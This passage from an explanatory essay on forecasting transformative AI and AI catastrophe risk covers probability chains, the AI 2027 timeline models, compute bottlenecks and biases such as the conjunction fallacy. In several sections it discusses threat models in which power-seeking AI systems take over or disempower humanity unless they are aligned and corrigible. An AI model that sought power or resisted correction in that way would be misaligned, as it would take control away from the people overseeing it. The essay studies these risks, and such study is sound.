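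But raising both steps to 100% lifts the final figure only from 0.4% to 1.7%. Better software could also bring AGI forward, leaving less time for wars and recessions to derail it. Raising the five derailment steps to 100% as well would still give only 4.4%. Anyone who accepts the estimates for running costs, robots and chips must therefore accept a probability below 5%, however good the software becomes. The 16% for running costs matters most of the three, and it also depends on algorithms, since a more efficient system needs less computation for the same work.

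One argument for a low chip estimate was that investors would hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars before seeing a return. That argument is weaker now. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast revision by the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

### Adding the time each obstacle should take

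*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains "benchmarks and gaps", the method used in one of the forecasts behind that scenario. The forecast's target is a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all of a leading company's programming. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

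The forecast starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic fit an S-shaped curve to past scores and estimate when AI will reach a score of 1.5, which they consider about as good as the best human's. The highest score was then about 0.6, and the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026. They then list what a system with that score would still lack, and estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied another set of estimates.

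| Gap, in months (median estimate) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they have missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
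| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each run of the simulation draws a length for every gap, shortens the total to account for AI tools speeding up research, and adds the result to the RE-Bench date. The median arrival was 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The probability of arrival by any deadline is the share of simulated dates that fall on or before it. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

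In this model, an obstacle that turns out to be harder than expected leads to a later date, whereas in the cascade it leads to a failure. In principle the two methods should agree. Suppose two obstacles each take either 5 or 15 years, with equal probability, and people can start on the second only after they finish the first. The total is 10, 20, 20 or 30 years, so there is a 75% chance of finishing within 20. A forecaster who multiplies probabilities will get the same answer if they account for the time the first obstacle uses up. A forecaster who judges each obstacle separately will give each a 100% chance of being overcome within 20 years, since neither can take more than 15, and will wrongly multiply these to get 100%.

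Adding up gaps works only if the list is complete. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. Lifland and Jurkovic add time for any gaps they have missed, but no data could show how much to add. Estimates range from 3 months to FutureSearch's 14.7.

A longer attack came in June 2025 from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique calls the gaps model worse than simply extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI can do. It also disputes the assumption that this trend may speed up. In the simpler model that Lifland and Jurkovic publish alongside, the length first doubles in 4.5 months, and in the accelerating version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An unlimited number of doublings then takes

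4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this assumption, AI could do tasks of any length within four years, so the task length required of the superhuman coder hardly matters. Lifland gave the accelerating version a 45% probability.

The forecasters accepted several criticisms. They agreed that the maximum RE-Bench score was a guess, though they thought using it was better than fitting no curve. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and said that it might be best to remove RE-Bench from the gaps model. Lifland had already revised the model in May, which moved his median from 2028 to 2030. titotal considered the revision an improvement but thought most of the objections still applied.

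By 2026 the team had a new model, which has no list of gaps. It forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team's preferred evidence is now "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In a simple version of the model, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which give

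5 × log₂(19 / 1) = about 21 months

The estimated wait depends on uplift, which companies measure badly. Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value, which would lengthen it to 44 months. Nevertheless, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and task length gave Kokotajlo almost the same date. All of these forecasts assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out regulation and wars, for which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make deductions.

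The team still adjusts the result by judgement. One of the three forecasters thought the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%, partly to allow for problems the model might have missed. Lifland also moved his forecast later for this reason, but by less than he had in 2025.

### Treating an obstacle as evidence

The odds form of Bayes' rule can turn an obstacle into an adjustment without a list of steps or an estimate of the delay in months. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before looking at what today's systems can do. The forecaster then learns that AI still can't pick up a new job from a few weeks of experience. The chance that this problem would still be unsolved today is 60% if transformative AI is coming by 2040 and 90% if it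 isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/90, or two-thirds, which lowers the odds to 1 to 6 and the probability to 14%.

If researchers had already solved the problem, the ratio would have been 40/10, or 4, and the odds would have risen to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. A solution would have changed the forecast much more than the lack of one, which is only weak evidence because most people would have expected the problem to be unsolved in either case. The forecaster thought there was an 84% chance of finding the problem unsolved and a 16% chance of finding it solved. Averaging 14% and 50% with these weights gives the original 20%, as it should.

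If an obstacle would certainly still exist today whether or not transformative AI is coming by 2040, its presence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. Someone who multiplies probabilities can easily miss this, because the obstacle is real and people have to overcome it.

### Would a shortage of computing power stop AI from improving itself?

Many of the forecasts that predict advanced AI soonest rely on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. The usual objection is that testing ideas takes computing power, or compute, so even a million AI researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same chips.

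Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines this objection with a formula that economists use to describe how labour and machines combine:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, by people or AI. Davidson sets α, the weight on compute, to one half. All three quantities start at 1, their present level. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) controls how well more thinking can make up for a lack of compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, what remains is (1/2)^(1/ρ), so progress can never go faster than 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace. The formula gives these speeds:

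| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, and argued that a software explosion would end before algorithms became ten times more efficient. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. If these estimates hold for AI research, its maximum speed is between 2 and 100 times today's.

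He gives several reasons why they may not hold. The studies mostly compare situations where the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. They also measure what happens when firms hire more workers, not when workers become smarter or think faster. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ are closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might need decades to reorganise, but fast AI researchers might need only weeks.

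The formula also treats compute as the fixed input, although researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and he thinks it didn't.

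He bases his choice of ρ mainly on how fast progress could possibly go. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers with today's compute would speed up progress less than tenfold. Even a 30-fold limit seems too low to him, since they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small tests. A maximum speed-up above 30-fold means ρ lies between about −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute matters little at first but could seriously limit progress later.

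Davidson then estimates a 10–40% chance that an explosion happens despite the bottleneck, meaning software improvements worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, in under a year and without more hardware. He calls these numbers very tentative and does not calculate them from his range for ρ. The formula helps show what a given opinion implies, but the estimate of ρ comes from an intuition about maximum speed. As Davidson acknowledges, a sceptic who thinks a tenfold limit is perfectly plausible can use the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion.

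Data from AI companies haven't settled the matter either. Researchers later used spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek to estimate how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When they treated compute as the input, the two seemed to replace each other easily (a ρ of about 0.6). When they instead used the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, extra labour was almost useless without more experiments. Which result is right depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. The researchers leaned towards the second, but many of their figures for wages and research compute were guesses.

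### Counting an obstacle twice

An adjustment is a mistake if the starting figure already includes it. Davidson's base rate for AGI, for example, comes from other ambitious research fields, whose success rates already reflect delays from wars, recessions and technical dead ends. Suppose someone starts from his 8% and multiplies it by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities that war, pandemics and depression won't derail AGI. Together these multiply to 60%, which lowers the estimate to 4.8%, but most of that reduction counts the same dangers twice.

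Only the difference from the past calls for an adjustment. If events of this kind had a 20% chance of derailing the earlier fields over a similar period, and the forecaster expects 30% for AI, the right factor is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, which lowers the 8% to 7%. This requires estimating how much of this risk the base rate already includes, which forecasters rarely do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mostly avoid the problem because they build their figure from separate steps and have no overall base rate to adjust.

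A trend can also include the effects of obstacles. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* considers whether AI's poor judgement and unreliable alignment will hold back automated coding. These faults have already reduced how much AI helps programmers, so the measured growth in uplift reflects that effect, and deducting for it again would count it twice. A further deduction is legitimate if an obstacle will matter more than it has so far. For example, if technical skill improves faster than judgement, poor judgement could become the main limit and slow the trend. The size of the deduction should depend on how much worse the obstacle will get.

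### Obstacles that have a way round them

Multiplying by the chance of overcoming an obstacle also assumes that the outcome can't be reached any other way. If it might be, the forecaster has to add the probability of reaching it that way, as Carlsmith did for routes outside his chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognise this for robots, and invite readers who think AGI could transform the economy without them to replace the 60% with 100%. A reader who was unsure might put the chance of that at 50%, which would make the factor 60% + 40% × 50%, or 80%. Doing the same for fast learning raises its factor from 40% to 70%. Together, the two changes raise the final figure from 0.4% to 0.9%. The same adjustment can't be made for running costs, because a cost below $25 an hour is part of how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI.

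People also disagree about whether data is such an obstacle. Davidson told Transformer that the market economy would "find a way" past a shortage. He expects AI researchers to discover methods that need far less data, and points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks better learning methods can't replace information that doesn't exist yet. Much of what a chip engineer knows isn't written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he suspects it would take months to gather enough recordings, and that the first attempt to use them would fail.

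Reed expects such problems to delay the process by several years, so his objection is best treated as time added to a forecast. If a forecaster instead treated it as a 50% chance that AI never gets past the shortage, the estimate for 2100 would fall by half, although a delay of a few years should barely change it.

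## Does splitting an outcome into many steps bias the answer?

Critics of Carlsmith's six premises and of the ten-step cascade suspected that the number of steps had pushed both figures down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which sets out his argument, warns that people can use this method to make almost any claim look improbable, including claims that turn out to be true.

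His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver wrote that Trump had to get through six stages, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Since 0.5^6 is 1.6%, he put Trump's chance of nomination at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance (50% × 50%) of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of nomination at 75%.

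Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August, and places the mistake in the last two stages. Correcting only those stages raises the forecast to 6.25% × 75%, or 4.7%. That is three times Silver's figure but still low, so most of the surprise came from the first four stages.

Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* instead blames analysts' commitment to "The Party Decides", a theory that party insiders largely determine the nominee. That commitment, it argues, made it hard for them to accept what the polls showed. Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, and late in 2015 he was still putting Trump's chances "considerably" below 20%. Someone with a prior that low would probably have given a low number even without splitting the outcome into stages, so the episode is weak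 evidence against splitting.

### High probabilities feel overconfident

Yudkowsky's argument contains three separate mechanisms, and the simplest is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and ten at 80% multiply to 11%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% for any step can't give a ten-step outcome more than 60%, however likely it is. To reach 90%, the steps would have to average about 99%. People who have read that experts tend to be overconfident may be especially reluctant to give probabilities that high.

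Nate Soares gave a rule of thumb for this in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer tends towards 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the method. His own estimate was also lower with more steps: 77% with three, but 69% when he quickly put numbers on all six premises and multiplied them.

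Carlsmith's two versions don't show this pattern. By Soares's rule, going from six premises to three should have made the answer about eight times as high, but it fell from 5.1% to 4.6%. This is only mild evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because he presumably knew the long version's result when he assigned probabilities in the short one.

The same timidity at each step lowers the final probability more in a longer chain. If the correct odds at every step were double those given, Carlsmith's figure would rise from 5.1% to 17.6%, a factor of 3.4, and the ten-step cascade's would rise from 0.4% to 3.3%, a factor of 8. Nobody has shown that any of these forecasters were this timid, but the mistake would be hard to notice in any single step.

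### Imagining that the earlier steps have happened

Yudkowsky thinks that even people who remember to assume the earlier steps happened don't change their minds enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than living through it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate is either strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 30% chance. A forecaster thinks there is one chance in three that the candidate is strong. The probability of passing the first stage is then 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 30%, which is 50%, the same as Silver's. But the probability of passing all six is

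1/3 × 0.9^6 + 2/3 × 0.3^6 = 17.8%

which is 11 times the 1.6% that comes from using 50% every time. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong (98%) and has a 79% chance of passing the other two, close to what the markets gave Trump.

The steps leading to an AI catastrophe could be linked in a similar way. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith named general incompetence and a fast, concentrated jump in AI's abilities as possible common causes. He was also considering raising his estimate for his fifth premise, because in worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may often be able to take over completely.

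He thought other premises had little to do with each other. For example, how hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious connection with when AI arrives. If the early premises proved true, that would support the later ones only by giving us more reason to trust the rest of MIRI's picture.

When steps share a common cause, Carlsmith's remedy is to make that cause a premise. In the example, the forecaster could estimate the probability that the candidate is strong (1/3) and the probability that a strong candidate passes all six stages (53%). Multiplying the two gives 17.7%, which is nearly all of the candidate's overall chance of passing.

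### Steps that turn out not to be needed

Trump won enough delegates before the convention, so the convention fight that Silver counted as his sixth stage never happened. Carlsmith meant his allowance for routes outside his chain to cover cases like this.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds a fork into its formula. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over with probability p₂. The takeover ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment unless the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. With p₃ and p₄ as the probabilities that it fails on the first and, if not, on the second,

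p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the answer is about 19%. Someone who mistook the two failures for successive steps that must both happen would multiply the four numbers and get about 6%.

Listing alternative routes to an outcome can instead bias the estimate upwards. Suppose a forecaster considers ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each 5%, because a lower number would seem dismissive. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been just under 10%. Soares's rule also applies in reverse, since giving each of six alternatives a middling probability moves the answer towards 63 in 64.

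### What a single guess leaves out

The chain rule is a theorem, so correct conditional estimates always multiply to the correct answer. Any bias must come from the estimates or from leaving out other routes to the outcome. Yudkowsky still recommends giving up the method, arguing that even Silver couldn't use it safely.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that his estimates were conditional, that he knew of no other plausible route, and that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough. He conceded that it is hard to take imagined surprises into account, and that his first attempt had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

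He pointed out that two examples can't show whether the method usually helps. His better-tested example was businesses that predict how many people will become customers by estimating each step along the way, which he said works much better than guessing the final rate. That is good evidence that multiplication works when the inputs are good. But a business can check its estimate for each step against its own records, and no such records exist for AI takeover.

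A stronger argument for splitting is that some claims do require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone who judged that prediction as a whole, for fear of listing too many stages, would ignore the best reason to doubt it. Arguments about AI often have a similar structure, even when nobody writes it out. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed speakers' arguments about AI risk and found a median of five premises, with at least one left unstated in 76% of cases. Not all of these premises are necessary steps, but they are easy to miss in a single guess, as Carlsmith warned.

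Some psychologists say that people given a chain of independent events fail to multiply the probabilities. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why. This explanation seems plausible, since in everyday life one success often makes the next more likely.

Using fewer premises reduces the bias towards tiny probabilities, but a short chain isn't neutral either. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Someone who is vaguely unsure about both and assigns 50% to each will get 25%, whereas six premises at 50% would give 1.6%. Carlsmith regards three premises as close to the minimum for his argument, because AI's arrival, the difficulty of making it safe and people's failure to cope are separate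 claims that someone can reasonably be unsure about.

### Counting the steps needed for survival

Soares's deeper complaint is that Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on a series of conditions and gives survival the remaining probability. Soares reverses this. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy (75%), and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares says these aren't his own numbers, only ones that a person trying to be suitably uncertain might give.

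With the same beliefs, if the three conditions are independent and a catastrophe happens only if all three go wrong, its probability is 50% × 25% × 40%, or 5%. The whole difference comes from the mixed cases, in which some conditions go well and others badly, and which have a total probability of 72.5%.

| Chance of survival in the mixed cases | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100% (everything must go wrong for a catastrophe) | 5% |
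| 50% | 41% |
| 0% (everything must go right for survival) | 77.5% |

Carlsmith's main objection to the survival chain was that its steps aren't all necessary for survival. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The same objection applies to a catastrophe chain whose steps aren't all necessary for catastrophe. Neither framing is neutral, and choosing between them means deciding how many failures the world can withstand, which is a question about AI and institutions.

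In his review of Carlsmith's report, Eli Lifland makes the related point that players of strategy board games often plan towards positions from which they expect to win, and he thinks forecasters should look for the equivalent with AI. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular set of systems will disempower humanity, but lasting safety requires that nobody deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, there would be only a 36% chance that all of them avoided it.

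Carlsmith replied that aiming for a good future is too broad a target, because it includes the misuse of safe AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that his report could have emphasized more the goal of reaching a state in which no one deploys dangerous systems. Lifland suggested making both estimates and reconciling them, and Soares also wants forecasters to compare a chain for catastrophe with a chain for survival. If the two products don't add to 100%, either some estimates are wrong or the chains leave out futures such as the mixed cases above.

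### A detailed story can seem likelier than its ending

Psychologists have studied several ways in which the description of an event affects how probable people judge it to be. No participant in the experiments below was asked to multiply a chain of conditional estimates, so the results are only indirect evidence in the dispute.

The best-known study found that detail can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

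The researchers also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% and 0.47%, so adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate when it should have lowered it.

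This result applies fairly directly to people who read a vivid story of an AI takeover and then estimate its probability, and it suggests their estimates will be too high. Splitting the story into steps should help, because each extra step can only lower the product. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people judge how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this judgment influences their estimate of the probability that both happen. In a chain, people estimate the probability of the cause and the probability of the effect given the cause separately. Yudkowsky himself warned in an earlier essay, *Burdensome Details*, that the conjunction fallacy could lead futurists to tell detailed histories of the future that sound far too plausible.

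Tversky and Kahneman noted that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a careful plan working, seem likelier than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. If so, a detailed plan for keeping AI under control would also sound more reliable than it is, which lends some support to Soares and Lifland.

### Listing the parts of an event

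The effect is different when the parts are joined by "or". According to *Support Theory* (1994), people judge an event more probable when a description "unpacks" it into the ways it could happen, and less probable when the description unpacks the alternatives to the event.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. All the doctors knew that their probabilities had to add up to 100%. Half of them were given two diagnoses and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The others were given a list with three more diagnoses, and they gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the doctors with the shorter list and 16% from those with the longer one.

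In another test, 52 expert physicians read about a man with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes, from death in hospital to more than ten years of life. The average answers for the four outcomes added up to 164%. With only two outcomes, survival or death in hospital, the averages from two groups of students added up to 99%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains both results with a model of judgement in which the excess over 100% is zero for two exhaustive options and grows with each one added. *Medicine in words and numbers* found the effect of longer lists again with three other medical cases, whether people answered in words or numbers.

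For AI, the direction of the bias depends on whether the question details the ways an outcome could happen or the ways it could fail to happen. A forecaster who considers cyberattacks, engineered viruses and loss of control one at a time will probably give a higher total than one who is asked simply about catastrophe. Splitting a catastrophe into necessary steps has the opposite effect, because it draws attention to ways of avoiding one, such as not building the systems, making them safe or regaining control. Similarly, the cascade's separate steps for war, pandemics and depression draw attention to reasons why transformative AI might not arrive. This may lower an estimate even if the forecaster conditions correctly and is willing to give high probabilities. But unpacking can also remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, as it may have done for the doctors, and then the changed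 estimate may be the better one.

### Drifting towards equal shares

When people know little, they tend to divide the probability equally among the options they have in mind. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they think of two possibilities and start near 1/2. Asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday, they think of seven and start near 1/7, though the event is the same. Fox and Rottenstreich reported this effect, called partition dependence, in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). On such questions, 49% of people given the many-option wording answered with exactly an equal share, compared with 19% of those given the yes-or-no wording. The effect persisted when people had some knowledge. Those who had read part of a recommendation letter gave the candidate a median 40% chance of success under one wording and 23% under the other.

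The original groups were small, with 20 to 74 people each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the effect on probabilities, though it was weaker. They found no consistent support for the effect on one of the original questions, or in the study where people chose between real options instead of giving a number.

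*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes that people start by giving each possible outcome the same probability and then adjust too little. Their estimate for each yes-or-no step in a chain would then be too close to 50%. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of ten steps is 90% likely but writes 80%, a quarter of the way to 50%. This alone lowers the probability of all ten from 35% to 11%. When the forecaster thinks the steps are improbable, the same bias raises the result. Two steps at 10% each should give 1%, but they give 4% if the forecaster writes 20% for both.

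A single yes-or-no question about extinction also pulls answers towards 50%, which would raise the estimate of anyone who thinks extinction unlikely. If the question instead listed five possible futures, one of them extinction, the pull would be towards 20%. These effects should be strongest among people who have thought least about AI, since they have the least reason to move away from giving each option an equal probability.

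## How far does the final figure move when a weakly held prior moves?

A forecaster holds a prior weakly if rewording the question can move it from 50% to 20%. How far the final figure then moves depends on whether the forecaster multiplies the prior by other estimates or updates it on evidence.

### Changing one factor in a chain

The headline figure of a chain is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

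If a forecaster multiplies any one factor by k and keeps the other estimates, the product P becomes k × P. This holds wherever the factor comes in the chain, and whether the forecaster studied it for a year or guessed it.

Carlsmith's probabilities for his last five premises multiply to 7.9%, so his final figure is 7.9% of whatever probability he gives the first premise, that APS systems become feasible by 2070. The reviewers who estimated each premise gave the first one between 10% and 90%. With his other numbers unchanged, those estimates would give final figures from 0.8% to 7.1%. The reviewers disagreed far more about the third premise, that such systems are hard to make safe. Their lowest and highest estimates, 0.1% and 80%, would give final figures of 0.01% and 10%.

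Raising a factor from 95% to the maximum of 100% increases the result by only about 5% of its value, while raising one from 40% to 100% multiplies it by 2.5. Lowering any factor far enough can bring the result arbitrarily close to zero. A change of a given number of percentage points also matters more when the factor is small. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's cascade, adding ten points to the 16% for running costs raises the final figure from 0.40% to 0.65%, but adding ten points to the 70% for avoiding derailment by war raises it only to 0.46%.

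Halving one factor in a chain halves the chain's product, but it lowers a total that includes other routes by a smaller proportion. If a chain gives 5% and separate routes add another 5%, halving one factor in the chain lowers the total from 10% to 7.5%.

### Changing the prior in Bayes' rule

Suppose two forecasters have prior odds O₁ and O₂, and agree that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of L. Their final odds are O₁ × L and O₂ × L. Dividing one by the other gives

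(O₁ × L) / (O₂ × L) = O₁ / O₂

The final odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so when the prior odds change by some factor, the final odds change by the same factor. If two forecasters use the same likelihood ratio and one starts with ten times the odds of the other, their final odds will also differ by a factor of ten, however strong the evidence is. Their final probabilities will differ by less, because a probability can't go above 100%.

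| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.55% |
| 20 | 2% | 17% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

With a likelihood ratio of 20, which is strong evidence by everyday standards, the answer still depends mainly on the prior. A forecaster who could as easily have started at 1% as at 10% would finish at 17% or 69%, depending on that choice. With a ratio of 1,000, even the lowest of the three priors, 0.1%, rises to 50%. With a ratio of 100,000, all three priors lead to figures between 99% and 99.99%, a difference that matters for few purposes.

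Priors stop mattering in this practical sense when the likelihood ratio is much larger than the odds against the outcome under the most sceptical prior. If those odds are m to 1, reaching a probability of 95% (odds of 19 to 1 in favour) takes a likelihood ratio of 19 × m. For a prior of 0.1%, that is about 19,000. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the ratio.

Evidence against an outcome produces less agreement than it seems to. With a likelihood ratio of 1/20, all three forecasters end up with probabilities below 1%, but the highest is still 110 times the lowest, which is a large difference if the outcome is extinction.

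Likelihood ratios in the thousands usually come from repeated observations. If each of 15 independent observations is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under another, their combined ratio is 2^15, or about 33,000. An insurer with thousands of drivers can collect that much evidence quickly. A one-off outcome has no repeated cases to observe, and the outcome itself would settle the question too late to help. Until then, optimists and pessimists mostly expect to see the same things. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe in the 2040s and someone who expects none would both have predicted no catastrophe by 2026, so the absence of one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

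The laboratory trial with 153 novices, described earlier, is close to the best evidence available on these questions. It lowered the median forecast of the risk of a human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds. The middle half of the initial forecasts covered a 200-fold range, and would still have covered a 200-fold range if that ratio had been applied to every forecast.

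### Two people who both say 10%

So far a prior has been a single number, but people also differ in how firmly they hold it. Statisticians often describe both the level of a prior and its firmness with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads a person's belief over all the success rates that a repeatable event might have. It works like the imaginary trials in Davidson's method: the forecaster reasons as if they had already seen a successes and b failures. Their probability for the next trial is the average of the distribution, a/(a + b). After s real successes and f real failures it becomes

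(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both have an average of 10%, but the first puts 90% of its probability on rates between 0.6% and 28%, and the second between about 6% and 15%.

| After seeing | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(10, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10% | 10% |
| 1 success | 18% | 11% |
| 10 failures | 5% | 9% |
| 100 failures | 0.9% | 5% |
| 300 successes in 1,000 trials | 30% | 28% |

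A single success nearly doubles the first forecaster's estimate and hardly moves the second's. After 1,000 trials their estimates almost agree, because the real trials far outnumber the imaginary ones in their priors.

The headline figure doesn't show this difference, because the probability of a single event is the average over all possible rates, whatever their spread. Both forecasters say 10% and would accept the same bet on the next trial. The difference partly shows up with a longer deadline. The chance of at least one success in ten trials is 53% under Beta(1, 9) and 63% under Beta(10, 90), because Beta(1, 9), the looser prior, gives more weight to rates so low that ten trials would probably all fail.

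Firmness in this sense determines how much people should respond to evidence about other cases, but not to evidence about the case at hand. If a clue is 20 times as probable when the next trial will succeed as when it will fail, both forecasters go from 10% to 69%, because Bayes' rule uses only the average. So someone whose 10% for an AI catastrophe is a loosely held base rate should react strongly on learning how often other dangerous technologies escaped control. But a test result that bears only on AI should move them no more than it moves anyone else at 10%.

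Most AI forecasters don't count imaginary trials, so they need another way to say how firmly they hold a prior. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, calls this resilience and measures it by how far an estimate would probably move with more thought. For example, he is about 50% confident that a coin will land heads, and no amount of reading is likely to change that much. He is also about 50% confident that it is before noon in a place he has never heard of, but a few seconds on the internet would move that estimate close to 0% or 100%.

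### A model whose makers don't endorse its answers

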